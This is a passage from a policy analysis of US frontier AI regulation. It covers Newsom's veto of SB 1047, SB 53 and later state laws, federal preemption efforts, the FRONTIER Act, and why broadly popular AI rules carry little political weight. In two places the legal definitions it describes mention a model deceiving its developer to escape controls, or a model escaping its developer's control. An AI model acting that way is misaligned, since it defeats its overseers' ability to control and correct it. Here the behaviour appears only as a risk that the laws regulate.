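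The bill kept its majority after the changes. *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act*, on Kris Yotam's wiki, gives the final votes as 48 to 16 in the Assembly on 28 August and 30 to 9 in the Senate the next day. Engadget's *California Gov. Newsom vetoes bill SB 1047* put the Assembly vote at 41 to 9, but the roll call in FastDemocracy's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) lists 48 members in favour. Overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber, or 54 Assembly members and 27 senators, so the bill had enough votes in the Senate but was six short in the Assembly. California's legislature has not overridden a governor in more than four decades.

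### Newsom's reasons for the veto

Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and that a California-only law might be justified if Congress did nothing. He objected that the bill covered only the largest and most expensive models, which could give the public a "false sense of security" because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. The bill also did not consider whether a company used its system in a high-risk setting, for critical decisions or with sensitive data. He wanted rules that were based on evidence about AI capabilities and could keep pace with the technology.

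SB 53 is a good test of these objections, because Newsom signed it.

- **Size.** SB 53 uses the same computing threshold, 10^26 operations.
- **Specialised models.** SB 53 leaves them out completely, since it applies only to models that developers train on broad data for general use.
- **Setting.** The frontier duties in SB 53 do not depend on where or how a company uses its model.
- **Adaptability.** Under SB 1047 a state agency would have updated the computing thresholds every year by regulation. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend changes to the legislature.

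Newsom's demand for evidence helps explain why he vetoed SB 1047 but signed SB 53, which none of these four objections does. On the day of the veto, he announced that outside experts would help the state develop rules (*Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley*, Los Angeles Times, 2024), and SB 53 followed their report. A law that makes companies disclose their risk assessments also produces evidence for later rules. Newsom did not oppose AI legislation in general. The law firm Pillsbury (2024) counted 38 AI bills that reached him that session, and he wrote in his veto message that he had signed more than a dozen in the previous 30 days.

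The case that Newsom yielded to pressure starts with the California Chamber of Commerce, which had asked for the veto and thanked him for it. The Chamber said the bill would have "stifled AI innovation" and put the state's position as a global hub at risk (CalChamber 2024). Newsom's veto message began with a similar point, that California was home to 32 of the world's 50 leading AI companies. Twelve days earlier, at a conference run by the software company Salesforce, he had said he was worried about the bill's chilling effect, especially on open-source developers, but the veto message did not mention open source. One of the three leaders he chose for the expert panel, the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had publicly opposed the bill that August.

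In later decisions, Newsom tended to sign lighter rules and veto stricter ones. In 2025 the legislature sent him two bills on companion chatbots, AI programs that people talk to as friends or partners. He signed SB 243, which requires operators to disclose that the chatbot is an AI and to have a protocol for users who express suicidal thoughts. He vetoed AB 1064, which EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, described as having more substantial limits. It would have kept children from using chatbots that could foreseeably encourage self-harm or engage in sexual conversation. *California Tech Legislation Roundup* (Williams and Tobin-Miyaji, 2025) counts six major technology bills that he vetoed that year.

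Newsom probably vetoed SB 1047 more because of how much it demanded of developers than because of which developers it covered. Lobbying may have persuaded him, or he may already have believed that strict rules would drive away an industry his state depends on. Supporters saw the veto as simply a failure of representation. Economic Security California Action made that complaint in the title of its press release, *Veto of Popular AI Safety Legislation Ignores Overwhelming Public Support* (2024).

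### What SB 53 kept and what it dropped

The expert panel's report, published in June 2025, recommended more transparency, incident reporting, whistleblower protections and independent evaluation of models. Wiener had introduced SB 53 earlier that year and built it around these ideas. The California State Legislature's *SB 53* (2025) lists Economic Security California Action, Encode and the Secure AI Project as sponsors. The first two had also sponsored SB 1047, so much of the same coalition settled for a weaker law.

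The Senate's final vote on SB 53 was 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025), almost the same as its 30 to 9 vote on SB 1047. Senators had been willing to pass the stricter SB 1047, so the governor's position determined how much could become law.

The table compares SB 1047 with the enacted text of SB 53, as reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 53* (2025). SB 53 imposes some duties on every frontier developer, but the most demanding ones apply only to companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

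| Provision | SB 1047 | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Training above 10^26 operations and $100 million | Training above 10^26 operations; most duties only above $500 million in revenue |
| Safety plan | Must meet a standard of reasonable care | Developer sets its own standards, publishes them and must follow them |
| Dangerous models | No release if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | No ban; developer publishes a report by the time of release |
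| Shutdown capability | Required before training | Not required |
| Independent audit | Every year from 2026 | Not required |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours, to the attorney general | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Whistleblower protection | Employees, contractors and some unpaid advisers | Employees who work on safety risks |
| Computing providers | Must identify large customers | No duty |
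| Maximum fine | 10 percent of training computing cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |
| Public computing cluster | Planned, subject to funding | Planned, subject to funding |

The most significant provision of SB 1047 missing from SB 53 is the ban on releasing a model with an unreasonable risk. It would have let a court decide that a company's precautions were not good enough. Under SB 53 the company decides what counts as an acceptable risk, and the state can penalise it only for breaking its own rules, failing to publish or report, or making misleading statements. The company can change those rules as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

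SB 53 also defines reportable incidents more narrowly than SB 1047 did. SB 1047 would have required a report if someone stole a model's weights and the theft demonstrably increased the risk of critical harm. SB 53's clause on stolen weights requires a report only if the theft results in death or injury.

SB 53 is stricter than SB 1047 in some ways. The attorney general can fine a large developer for failing to publish a plan or report an incident even if nobody was harmed, whereas the fines in SB 1047 required harm or an imminent threat. Large developers must also send the state summaries of the catastrophic risks from their internal use of their models, normally every three months. SB 53 also adds a new kind of reportable incident, in which a model deceives its developer to escape controls, outside a test designed to provoke that behaviour, and this materially increases catastrophic risk.

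The maximum fine of one million dollars is 0.2 percent of the annual revenue of the smallest company in the upper tier. The risk of bad publicity or private lawsuits may do more to make these companies comply.

### Audits become possible but not compulsory

Audits are the clearest example of a popular measure that California's legislators kept proposing and then removing. An earlier version of SB 53 would have required large developers to hire an independent auditor every year, but lawmakers removed the requirement before the final vote. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) lists three other bills whose earlier versions required audits: SB 243 and AB 1064 on chatbots, and SB 503 on AI in health care. By July 2026 the state had not enacted any requirement for independent AI audits.

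The committee's reason was that California had no system for deciding who could audit AI, by what standards and with what protection against conflicts of interest. It took this argument from an opposition letter by the Chamber of Commerce and three technology trade groups, which had called the AI auditing industry "virtually non-existent". The problem is real, since an audit means little without an agreed standard. But the industry is so small partly because there is little demand for audits, and a legal requirement would create demand. The same groups also opposed many of the bills for other reasons.

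Newsom signed two bills on 9 September 2026 that begin to build a system for independent assessment of AI. SB 813, by Senator Jerry McNerney, creates a process for recognising independent verification organisations, which would assess AI systems for safety. *Newsom Signs McNerney's Landmark Bill to Assess Artificial Intelligence Safety Risks*, from McNerney's office, describes it as a "voluntary flexible framework" that takes effect on 1 January. AB 1405 creates a public register of AI auditors. From 2029, auditors must register before selling the audits it covers.

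Neither law makes an AI developer hire an auditor. AB 1405 also became weaker in the legislature (CalMatters, *AB 1405*, 2026). An earlier version would have started in 2027 and barred auditors from taking a job with a company for 12 months after auditing it. The final version starts two years later and bars them from seeking a job with the company only while they are taking part in the audit.

The Chamber of Commerce, which had said that audits could not work without standards, also opposed SB 813 unless lawmakers amended it. It argued that the seven-member commission in the June version could not have enough expertise to set standards for every industry that uses AI, and it preferred established standards bodies. The signed version gives the job of writing standards to the state's Government Operations Agency.

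Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a digital rights group, told CIO Dive that the laws were a first step towards a system that requires more audits. OpenAI called them a step in the right direction but said it would prefer federal requirements.

### Other states

The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a trade group for technology companies, counted 1,134 state AI bills introduced in 2025 and 131 enacted, or about 12 percent, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026). CCIA wants Congress to override many state AI laws, and a high count helps its argument that companies face a confusing patchwork. The count also treats every bill alike, whether it bans a type of deepfake, creates a study group or regulates frontier developers. The 12 percent rate is therefore weak evidence of how strict the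 enacted laws are. It also cannot be compared with the adoption rates for popular policies in Gilens and Page's data, because several bills may propose the same policy.

The table sets out the main laws and bills from 2025 and 2026.

| Law or bill | Main duty | Status | Start |
|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents | Newsom signed, September 2025 | January 2026 |
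| California SB 813 | None for developers; sets up voluntary assessments | Newsom signed, September 2026 | January 2027 |
| California AB 1405 | AI auditors must register | Newsom signed, September 2026 | January 2029 |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety plan; report incidents within 72 hours | Hochul signed with amendments, December 2025 | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | As California SB 53, plus annual independent audits | Passed in May 2026; governor signalled he would sign | Audits from 2028 |
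| Texas HB 149 | No AI built with intent to cause certain harms | Abbott signed, June 2025 | January 2026 |
| Virginia HB 2094 | Reasonable care against discrimination in decisions such as hiring | Youngkin vetoed, March 2025 | None |

When Newsom signed SB 53, New York was still weighing its own bill, the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* noted. The version that legislators passed in June 2025 was closer to SB 1047. It would have banned the release of a frontier model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December only after legislators agreed to replace much of the text with wording close to SB 53. The revision dropped the ban and cut the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million.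 It kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents and a stronger role for the state, with a new office in the Department of Financial Services to oversee developers.

The legislatures of California and New York both passed bills banning the release of unreasonably dangerous models, and both governors would sign only a law without that ban. California's governor vetoed the bill, while in New York the possibility of a veto was enough to get the ban removed.

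Illinois's SB 315 goes further than the California law it was based on. According to the California committee's analysis, developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue must hire an outside auditor every year and give the auditor access to all the materials it reasonably needs. The auditor reports on whether the company has complied with the law and its own procedures, and on any conflicts of interest. The company must publish a summary, and state officials can see the full report. OpenAI and Anthropic both supported the bill. OpenAI had opposed SB 1047, which also required audits, so it probably objected to other provisions of that bill, or had changed its position by 2026.

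Connecticut's governor, Ned Lamont, a Democrat, opposed broad AI bills in 2024 and 2025, and both died in the state's House. In 2026 he signed one, SB 5. The trade group CCIA had opposed it at a hearing in March and asked him in May to veto it, warning that it would add to a fragmented regulatory environment. Business opposition therefore does not always stop a bill, even when the governor has been sceptical of regulation.

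Lawmakers in Texas and Virginia concentrated on AI that makes decisions about people, such as who gets a job or a loan, where public support for government checks is strongest. The original Texas proposal would have required companies to assess the risks of such systems. The law that Governor Greg Abbott signed mostly bans people from building or using AI with the intent to cause particular harms, such as inciting self-harm or discriminating unlawfully. Evidence that a system treats one group worse does not by itself prove intent, so a company that never tests its hiring software for discrimination can still comply.

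Virginia's bill, which resembled a 2024 Colorado law, would have required developers and users of high-risk systems to take reasonable care against discrimination and to assess the systems' effects. Governor Glenn Youngkin, a Republican, vetoed it, arguing that existing laws on discrimination, privacy and data already protected consumers and that the bill's rigid rules would burden small firms. Newsom had complained that SB 1047 ignored whether AI was used for critical decisions. Virginia's bill covered such decisions, so its veto shows that a bill aimed at use instead of size can run into much the same economic objection.

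Utah State Representative Doug Fiefia, a Republican, withdrew a bill in 2026 that would have required AI companies to publish safety protocols, report incidents and protect whistleblowers. He plans to reintroduce it, Keith (2026) reports in *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*. Fiefia said that public support for mandatory audits appeared strong, but that Utah lawmakers were considering how to require them without expanding government.

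### Progress, or disclosure without limits

Supporters of the new laws point out that before 2025 no American state had a statute specifically about the safety of frontier models. Companies that published safety plans did so voluntarily and could abandon them at any time. A large developer in California must now have a plan, follow it, and report serious incidents, and it can be fined for false statements about the plan. When Newsom signed SB 53, he said it protected communities while allowing the industry to thrive and "strikes that balance", The Hill reported. The law's findings state that companies had not been providing consistent enough information to protect the public, and they leave open the possibility of further legislation.

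The laws have also become stricter in at least one respect as they spread. Illinois lawmakers took California's text and added audits, a small extra burden for companies that already had to comply with the rest. That supports the argument for passing a modest law first and strengthening it later. But New York's version had a stricter ban until the governor's amendments, so using California's law as a model can also weaken a stronger bill to match it.

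Critics argue that a company can satisfy these laws by describing a danger accurately and then releasing the model anyway. Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations* notes that SB 53 has neither the audits nor the "kill switch" of earlier proposals. The public also sees only part of what companies disclose, because companies may redact trade secrets and security details from published documents, and incident reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the state will publish an annual summary of incidents without naming the companies.

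Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, made a similar criticism in a June 2026 essay that the California committee quotes. He wrote that it was time to "go beyond transparency to more serious and binding regulation of AI". He proposed that qualified third parties test the most powerful models, and that the government be able to block or reverse the release of unsafe ones, much as it does with aircraft. Anthropic could benefit from strict rules, which may be easier for a wealthy company to meet than for its smaller rivals, but the proposal would also apply to Anthropic's own models.

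The state laws go some way towards what people tell pollsters they want. Most Americans want independent experts to test AI, and most support a formal government review before companies release the most advanced models. SB 53 requires neither. An Illinois audit brings in outside experts, but they check whether a company has followed its plan and the law, not whether the model is safe enough to release. A company with a weak plan could therefore pass every year.

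## Federal law: no general AI statute and repeated attempts to override the states

Congress has passed a few narrow laws that touch on AI. The Take It Down Act, which President Donald Trump signed in May 2025, made it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. On 3 December 2026 he signed a law to speed up permits for energy projects. According to the Associated Press' *Trump signs bill to speed up permitting for energy projects*, federal regulators will have to require new data centres to plan to pay for any extra electricity demand or build their own power supply. Neither law requires developers to test models, accept audits or report incidents.

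Most of the federal argument over AI rules since 2025 has been about state laws. Republican leaders and the White House have tried to use a budget bill, a defence bill, an executive order and a proposed agency statement to stop states from enforcing those laws. A bipartisan House bill would also override some state laws, but it would replace them with federal duties.

### The ten-year moratorium

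In May 2025 House Republicans added a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws to the budget bill that contained Trump's tax cuts. It would have stopped states from enforcing almost any law that regulated AI models, AI systems or automated decision systems. The main exceptions were for laws that made AI easier to deploy or treated it like other technology. The moratorium would have covered chatbots and hiring software as well as frontier models, and it would not have replaced the state laws with federal rules.

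The House passed the bill on 22 May by 215 votes to 214. Marjorie Taylor Greene, a Georgia Republican, voted for it but later said that she had not known it contained the moratorium and would otherwise have voted against it, which would have defeated the bill.

The Senate took up the bill through reconciliation, a procedure that lets budget measures pass by a simple majority instead of the 60 votes most bills need. Provisions in such a bill have to affect the federal budget, so Ted Cruz, the Texas Republican who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee, turned the moratorium into a condition on federal money. States that wanted a share of a new $500 million fund would have had to stop enforcing their AI laws.

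State officials in both parties objected. Forty attorneys general wrote to Congress against the moratorium in May, followed by 17 Republican governors in June. Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, wanted to keep state laws that protect children online and prevent the imitation of musicians' voices. On 29 June she and Cruz agreed on a five-year version with exemptions for such laws. She abandoned the deal a day later, saying it could still let technology companies exploit children and artists. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium, according to Broadband Breakfast. Only Thom Tillis, a North Carolina Republican, voted to keep it.

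The margin makes the Senate look more opposed to preemption than it was. Cruz himself voted to remove the moratorium. After Blackburn left the deal, the moratorium's supporters expected to lose and had little to gain by voting for it. A day earlier, a five-year version had seemed likely to pass. Republican leaders tried again within five months, which they probably would not have done if they believed that nearly every senator opposed preemption.

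Public opinion probably helped defeat the moratorium, mostly through state officials. Governors and attorneys general stood to lose power, and Republican senators could not dismiss 17 Republican governors as partisan opponents. Most popular AI proposals have no similar group of officials with a personal reason to fight for them.

### The defence bill

Congress has passed a defence authorisation bill every year for more than six decades, so members often attach other measures to it. In November 2025 Steve Scalise, the House majority leader, said Republicans were considering using the bill to preempt state AI laws. Trump publicly demanded a single federal standard, either in the defence bill or in a separate one.

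State officials objected again, as did some Republicans in Congress. In early December Scalise said the defence bill was not the best place for the measure, and the final text left it out. Neither chamber voted on preemption, so voters have no record of which members wanted it and which blocked it.

### Executive Order 14365

Trump signed Executive Order 14365 on 11 December 2025, a few days after the defence bill appeared without a preemption provision. A president cannot cancel a state law by executive order, because preemption needs a basis in the Constitution or in a statute. The order therefore told the Justice Department to set up an AI Litigation Task Force solely to challenge state AI laws in court. It also made states with "onerous" AI laws ineligible for the money left over from a federal broadband programme after they have paid to build their networks.

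Alan Butler, director of the privacy group EPIC, wrote that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). The order could still change state policy without a court victory. Elon Musk's company xAI and the Justice Department sued over Colorado's 2024 law against AI discrimination, which Virginia's vetoed bill resembled. On 14 May 2026, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement focused on notifying people that a company is using AI. EPIC said the new law removed "many important safety and testing requirements".

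The lawsuits may not have been decisive. Polis, a Democrat, had expressed reservations when he signed the original law, and Colorado legislators had already postponed its start date. Federal pressure probably sped up a retreat that state politicians had begun for their own reasons.

White House staff also intervened directly in Utah against Doug Fiefia's frontier AI bill, which he later withdrew. On 12 February 2026 they wrote to the state Senate's majority leader that they were "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable" (Broadband Breakfast, *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'*, 2026). The bill had cleared a House committee without dissent but died in the Senate. Fiefia, a Republican, then challenged a sitting state senator, Dan McCay, and won the June primary by 69.5 to 30.5 percent. Opposing the White House on AI evidently did not ruin him with Republican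 voters, though the result does not prove that they were rewarding him for the bill.

### A framework and a proposed statement

On 20 March 2026 the White House published a legislative framework that asked Congress for a "minimally burdensome national standard". The framework has no legal force, and Congress has not enacted it. EPIC called it "light on protection and heavy on promotion of dangerous AI systems". Matt Schruers, who heads the technology trade group CCIA, said it emphasized the urgency of American leadership in AI, and warned that an overly restrictive approach might invite legal challenge.

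The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces the federal ban on unfair and deceptive business practices, made the next attempt. On 1 July its members voted 2 to 0 to seek comment on a proposed policy statement. Under the proposal, a law like Colorado's 2024 act would be "impliedly preempted to the extent it conflicts with a federal regulatory scheme". Courts sometimes find that federal law impliedly preempts a state law even though Congress wrote no preemption clause, for example because a company could not obey both the state law and federal law.

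The legal basis for the FTC's argument is weak because Congress has passed no general AI law for state laws to conflict with, so the agency has to rely on older, broader laws. EPIC told the FTC that the agency has no authority to preempt state law. A policy statement also only gives an agency's interpretation of the law, which judges can reject. The FTC's statement was still a proposal at the end of November 2026.

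### How the choice of vehicle weakens opinion

Must-pass bills make it harder for voters to hold anyone responsible for a particular measure. A House member who liked the tax cuts but disliked the moratorium had one vote to cast on both. Public opposition can stop such a measure only if some members care enough to hold up the whole bill or force a separate vote. The House passed the moratorium as part of a package, but Blackburn's amendment forced a separate vote in the Senate, where the moratorium lost 99 to 1.

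Must-pass bills can also carry popular restrictions. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that at the end of November 2026, House leaders of both parties supported adding limits on AI chip sales to China to the next defence bill. Attaching a measure to a must-pass bill therefore helps when party leaders agree on it, but this was not enough to pass preemption in 2025.

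Preemption failed both times it came up in Congress in 2025, but Trump's executive order needed no vote there and took effect as soon as he signed it. Opponents could defeat the moratorium by persuading senators, but to overturn the order they have to persuade either a president who cannot run for a third term or judges, who do not answer to voters. However, the next president can revoke the order just as quickly.

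### From a three-year freeze to the FRONTIER Act

On 4 June 2026, Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, published a discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, that combined preemption with federal rules. It would have barred states for three years from regulating the development of AI models and codified existing federal programmes (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*).

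Both sides criticized the draft. An AI safety group said the draft did too little to counter the dangers of advanced AI (Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws*, 2026). Trahan's office acknowledged that the draft would override a California law requiring companies to publish summaries of their training data, and Chip Roy, a conservative Texas Republican, called preemption a "non-starter" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). On 16 June, 203 state lawmakers from 42 states, including Fiefia, wrote that technology companies would "almost certainly weaponize such a provision in court" against state laws.

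On 23 July Obernolte and Trahan introduced a different bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925). LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists three Republican and three Democratic sponsors. The bill replaces the three-year freeze with a preemption clause that covers fewer subjects but has no end date. Some critics still attribute the freeze to the newer bill. Keith reports that Fiefia objected to it at a panel on 1 December, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI".

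#### What the bill would require

The table lists the duties in the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) as introduced. Each group of developers would also have the duties of the groups above it in the table. The dollar thresholds apply to the previous three years.

| Developer | Threshold | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier | Has trained, or begun training, a model using more than 10^26 operations | Publish a report on each new model by the time of release; report serious safety incidents within 72 hours |
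| Large frontier | Also more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety plan that meets federal minimum requirements; hire an outside auditor every year; register with the government |
| Very large frontier | Also more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed verifier to assess whether its precautions are adequate, with a report at least every six months |

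A new under secretary at the Department of Commerce would write the minimum requirements and license the verifiers, whereas under California's SB 53 each company sets its own standards. The federal audit would check whether a company had followed its plan, much like the Illinois audit, and the verifier would also judge whether the plan was good enough.

The bill's test for "good enough" is whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given how likely and how large each is. A risk counts as catastrophic if a single incident could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in property damage, for example through weapons assistance or a model escaping its developer's control. The test leaves a lot to judgement, because a verifier would have to put a value on both the benefits and the risk, and a company could argue that a model's medical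 or economic benefits justify a considerable chance of disaster.

Verifiers who found an imminent catastrophic risk would have 72 hours to refer it to the secretary of commerce, who could then suspend or restrict the model's development, release or internal use. A provisional order would last up to 45 days, and a final order would last 90 days unless the secretary renewed it on a new finding. Companies could ask for a hearing and then go to court. Anyone who deliberately broke an order could face up to ten years in prison. Breaches of the reporting and audit duties could bring fines of up to $1 million per violation per day, whereas fines under SB 53 don't multiply by the day.

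Two clauses limit what the government could do. The emergency power would be the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for coverage but not lower them, so if developers learned to train dangerous models with less computing power, only Congress could bring those models under the law. Newsom had raised a similar concern about smaller models when he vetoed SB 1047.

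#### What the states would lose

Section 9 of the bill would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers concerning disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reporting. The *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office names SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and Illinois's SB 315 as targets. States could still enforce general laws, regulate businesses that use AI, protect minors and decide what AI their agencies buy.

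The clause's ban on state reporting rules is broader than the bill's own reporting duties. The federal incident reports would cover only frontier models, but the ban applies to incidents involving "an AI model" of any size. Read literally, it would stop a state from using an AI law to require a developer of smaller models to report a security breach, even though the developer would have no federal duty to report it. The heading of the bill's paragraph containing the ban refers to "frontier AI", so a judge might read the ban more narrowly.

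The clause may also be narrower than its critics fear. Its list of forbidden subjects does not include bans on releasing dangerous models, so a state might still be able to pass a release ban like the one in SB 1047, which governors in California and New York have so far refused to accept. But the bill does not expressly protect such bans, so the courts would probably have to decide.

#### The November revision

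After the midterm elections gave Democrats control of the next House, Trahan began rewriting the bill. On 19 November she published a new summary that replaced Section 9(b) with floor preemption, but she had not released the full text by the end of the month. Lau and colleagues, citing Politico, write that the new version would also expand incident reporting and require disclosure and audits when companies use AI systems to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed to the changes, and Trahan might go ahead without him.

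A federal floor would preserve most state laws, but somebody would have to decide which of them are "more protective" than the federal one. New York's RAISE Act, for example, has the same 72-hour deadline for incident reports as the July bill but lower fines. A company could argue that the state law is weaker overall and should be preempted, while the state could point to a duty that the federal law lacks. The outcome would depend on whether judges compare whole laws or single provisions.

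The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees on the day its sponsors introduced it, and neither chamber has voted on it. If it does not pass before the current Congress ends in January 2027, it will lapse and sponsors will have to introduce it again.

### Voluntary promises and a proposed ban

While Congress debated, the White House turned to voluntary agreements. Mitchell's *Lawmakers Introduce Draft of Bill Preempting Some State AI Regulations* reports that around the end of May 2026 Trump signed an order asking some AI companies to give the government 30 days to review frontier models before release. On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. Trump called the accord morally binding, but it is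 not enforceable in court.

These arrangements resemble what people tell pollsters they want, including outside checks and government review of models before release. Unlike a statute, they let a company withdraw without penalty. They may still matter, since a company that broke a public promise to the president would risk its reputation and perhaps federal contracts.

The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, a bill Congress has not passed, is at the other end of the range. It targets AI that would far exceed human abilities, and is much closer than the FRONTIER Act to the pause that the Future of Life Institute asked about in its poll.

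### Polls on preemption

Annenberg found that far more people want the federal government to lead on AI than want the states to, and Common Sense Media found that most people want both to regulate it. These findings are compatible, because a person can want Congress to lead and still want states to add their own rules. Floor preemption would allow roughly that arrangement.

Annenberg's figure is therefore evidence of public support for a national standard, but weak evidence of support for one that cancels stricter state laws. Common Sense Media, a children's advocacy group that campaigned against the moratorium, has a stake in its poll's result, and "both" is easy to choose when the question mentions no cost. Neither poll described conflicting state laws or the expense of complying with them, which is the main argument for preemption.

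The two polls also did not cover the choice that the July version of the FRONTIER Act presents, between fairly strict federal rules that override state laws and weaker state rules with no federal law. Voters who want strong safety rules could reasonably prefer the federal rules. Polls on the 2025 moratorium cannot show which option voters prefer, because the moratorium included no federal rules in exchange.

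### One national standard or many state laws

Supporters of a national standard argue that companies selling the same AI systems in every state should not have to satisfy 50 legislatures. Schruers said that states could define AI products differently, and that inconsistent rules burden small companies most and might lead them to withdraw from some states. He cited online safety laws that require websites to verify users' ages while restricting the personal information they may collect to do so. Rep. Jay Obernolte's office makes a similar case for the FRONTIER Act, quoting a supporter who says it would give developers "a single, clear national standard to build on".

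CCIA estimates that preemption would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035, including about $561 billion in extra tax revenue from faster adoption of AI. The estimate depends on CCIA's own assumptions about how much state laws slow adoption and how much adoption raises output, so it is not independent evidence that state laws cost that much.

The complaint that state laws conflict is also weaker for frontier safety than for other subjects. New York and Illinois lawmakers modelled their frontier laws on California's, and a large company can meet most of the requirements of all three with one safety plan. Schruers's example of a real conflict involves age verification, which the FRONTIER Act would leave to the states as a protection for minors.

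Fiefia argued at the December panel that states have acted because Congress has not, and that they can test different approaches for Congress to copy. He was willing to leave catastrophic risks to the federal government, because they cross state lines, but wanted states to keep control of children's safety, deepfakes and fraud. That division is close to the one in the FRONTIER Act. Butler accepted the value of consistency but said Congress should match the strongest state protections instead of overriding them.

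Much of the disagreement is about whether Congress would keep a federal law up to date. A uniform rule is attractive if lawmakers revise it as the technology changes. Otherwise, a law that overrides stricter state laws would stay as first written, and states could not impose stricter requirements. This risk is serious because Congress has gone years without passing a general AI statute. The July bill would reduce it somewhat by letting the under secretary update the minimum requirements for safety plans, but an administration that disliked regulation could also keep those requirements weak. Letting stricter state laws stand would protect against both problems, but companies would not get the uniformity they want.

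### Popular measures and the law in force

The table compares five measures that polls ask about with the law at the start of December 2026. The figures in brackets for tests, audits and an agency show the percentage in favour in the Program for Public Consultation's 2026 survey, which asked about tests and audits of AI that makes critical decisions. The figure for slower development is the percentage who told AP-NORC that AI was developing too fast, which is not the same as supporting a law. The last column describes the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which is still a bill.

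| Measure | Federal law in force | State law in force | FRONTIER Act, if passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government tests before release (78) | None; the government asks some companies for a voluntary 30-day review | None; California makes developers publish their own risk assessments by the time of release | No government test; outside verifiers would assess the largest developers |
| Audits (74) | None; six companies have promised an outside auditor | None; the Illinois bill would require annual audits from 2028 | Annual audits for large frontier developers |
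| New federal agency (80) | None | Not applicable; New York's oversight office begins work under a law effective in January 2027 | A new under secretary within the Department of Commerce |
| Incident reports | No duty specific to frontier AI | California: within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger; New York: within 72 hours from January 2027 | Within 72 hours, or 24 hours if lives are at imminent risk |
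| Slower development (64) | None | None | No general limit; temporary orders against models that pose an imminent catastrophic risk |

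## Low salience: why broad support can carry little weight

Legislators voting on an AI bill have more reason to care how many constituents would vote differently because of it than how many agree with it. That number can be small even when support is broad, because supporters may choose their representative for other reasons. A poll that asks only whether people favour a rule measures support but not the issue's salience.

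### How a small minority can outweigh a majority

Suppose, with invented figures, that 75 percent of a district's voters favour an AI safety bill and 15 percent oppose it. If 2 percent of the supporters and 12 percent of the opponents would decide their vote on the bill, a representative who backs it gains the votes of 1.5 percent of the electorate and loses those of 1.8 percent. In a district with 300,000 voters, that is a net loss of 900 votes, even though supporters outnumber opponents five to one.

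If 10 percent of supporters based their vote on the bill, they would be worth 7.5 points against the same 1.8 from opponents, and backing it would gain the representative 5.7 points. The two sides are equal when 2.4 percent of supporters vote this way. A small rise in salience can therefore reverse a legislator's incentive even if polls stay at 75 to 15.

It is realistic to give the opponents the higher rate because the costs of a safety rule fall on a few companies, their investors and their staff, while any one voter's share of the benefit is small. The example leaves out campaign money and assumes that every vote cast on the issue depends on the candidates' positions. A voter who cares about AI but would have voted Democratic anyway gives neither candidate a reason to change position. Supporters also need to know how their representative voted, which is hard to tell when party leaders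 put a measure inside a must-pass bill.

### Why quiet issues favour business

In *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011), the political scientist Pepper Culpepper explained why low salience helps companies in particular. He studied corporate takeover rules in France, Germany, Japan and the Netherlands, a subject most voters ignore, and found that company managers usually got the rules they wanted. Politicians had little reason to master a technical subject that would not win them votes, so they relied on the managers' expertise and often left the details to informal committees that included business representatives. When many voters are paying attention, politicians have a reason to take their own position, and business expertise and private access matter less.

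AI is also a technical subject that companies know better than legislators. The California committee's argument about AI audits, for example, came from business groups. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) apply the same reasoning to federal policy in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*. They expect the technology lobby and the Trump administration's support for the industry to produce rules that favour faster development, unless the public mobilises on a large scale. This account also fits Lax and Phillips' finding that state policy matches majority opinion more often on salient issues.

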